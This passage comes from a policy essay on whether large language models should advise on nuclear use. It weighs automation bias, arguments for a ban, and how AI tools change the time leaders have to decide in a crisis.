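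He imagines a model that estimates China's response to a conventional strike on a naval base on the island of Hainan. Its invented estimates are a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20% of no response, 10% of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2% of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. If the true chance of any nuclear reply were 3% rather than the model's 12%, the most likely result of one strike would still be no nuclear reply (97% rather than 88%), so analysts could learn little about which figure was right even from a real war.

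Planners already make such guesses, though, and theirs are no easier to check. This is Peters's strongest argument, and it supports using models in peacetime to find reactions that planners have missed. RUSI recommends something similar. In peacetime, a planner can spend weeks examining a surprising suggestion and then reject it.

But Peters also describes a situation in which nobody has weeks. China has used a nuclear weapon, the president has ordered a reply, and a commander asks the model to compare strike options. Peters says commanders would treat the answer as "a single input", but experiments on automation bias suggest that calling it that won't determine how much weight they give it.

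Strategic Command emphasises speed, although General Cotton testified in 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". According to the Federation of American Scientists, he told a 2024 conference that AI and data tools could improve decisions, integrate nuclear and conventional operations and speed up data sharing with allies. He also called for research into how AI could affect nuclear decisions in unintended ways. Commanders reasonably fear losing an option, or a weapon, while staff are still collecting facts. That is a reason to collect facts faster, but it doesn't follow that a program should also recommend what to do.

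Shanahan thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. In 2025 he judged LLMs "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. Models have improved since then, so the claim that they are brittle needs fresh evidence, but nobody has solved the problem of opacity. Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in some uses of AI, such as warhead safety, and says the goal is to understand the consequences rather than halt adoption. He would accept outright prohibitions where evaluation shows that the combined effects are bad enough.

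Keeping the present system as a precaution also carries risks, because human staff omit things and misread adversaries. Still, governments have decades of experience with those faults, and a bad tool could repeat one mistake in every office that uses it.

Some critics would go further and bar AI advice on nuclear use altogether. Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting is the closest Congress has come to such a ban. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* objects to "unconstrained use" and warns that commanders may receive "algorithm-generated menus" that leave out more creative answers. These objections support at least strict limits.

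The argument for a complete ban is that tests can't rule out a rare disaster, people under pressure won't catch every error, and staff can write a few options without the tool if they have a day. A ban is also easier to explain than a list of conditions that officials may relax in an emergency. It would still allow useful checks, since ordinary software can block a page of options that has no entry for holding fire.

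The main objection is that banning AI from the final page would leave it in the reports that page is based on, where it may be harder to see. Staff who secretly used a chatbot would also have a reason to remove the label. And a ban would give up the LLM's ability to draft a case for an interpretation that everyone in the room has dismissed.

The case for a ban is strongest when a leader has only minutes to decide, because the plans already exist and nobody has time to check new text from the tool. It is weaker when staff have days and use the tool for a task whose errors they can find. An approver could ban the first use and allow the second.

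### Whether a tool gives the leader more time

Supporters and critics disagree about how AI would affect the time available for decisions. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that AI could give decision-makers more time by processing large amounts of satellite and radar data. The Arms Control Association says that warfare with AI will compress the time for "meaningful human judgment". Both could be right, because AI could speed up staff work while warfare with AI still leaves the leader less time to think.

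Suppose that, in the invented case, the president has 24 hours to respond to the explosion at sea, and staff need 10 of them to draft the options. That leaves 14 hours to consider them. If a tool drafted the options in one hour and checking them took three more, the president would have 20. But if advisers see that the options are ready and bring the decision forward to hour 12, the president has only 8 hours to consider them, even though the tool worked just as well.

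The adversary can also use up the time saved. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* reports a warning that AI surveillance could threaten the survival of nuclear forces and increase pressure for rapid decisions. A government that fears losing its missiles may feel it has to act sooner, which leaves its opponent less time as well. In that case, a tool that drafts quickly only makes up for time lost because of other AI.

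RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study of non-nuclear command and control for the British Foreign Office, describes how machine learning can quickly identify patterns and suggest courses of action, but also how misinformation and AI-generated content make reliable information harder to find. Options can therefore be drafted faster but take longer to check. The published summary doesn't quantify either effect, so it doesn't show whether leaders gain or lose time overall.

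RAND defines strategic stability as a situation in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first. Under this definition, a tool could give one leader more time to think and still make the situation less stable, if the adversary believed the tool would also help that leader strike first. Shanahan likewise warns that the mere perception of AI in nuclear command could be destabilising.

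In 2025 an assembly of Nobel laureates in Chicago proposed ways to keep human control and preserve leaders' decision time in a nuclear crisis, according to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*. A government could help protect that time by making it a condition of a tool's approval that staff not move a decision earlier merely because the drafts are ready.

An approver can also measure whether the tool gives the leader more time to think. In exercises with and without the tool, observers should record how many minutes pass between the leader receiving checked options and deciding, and how many questions the leader asks in that time. If staff deliver the options six hours earlier and the leader also decides six hours earlier, the tool has made the process faster but given the leader no extra time.
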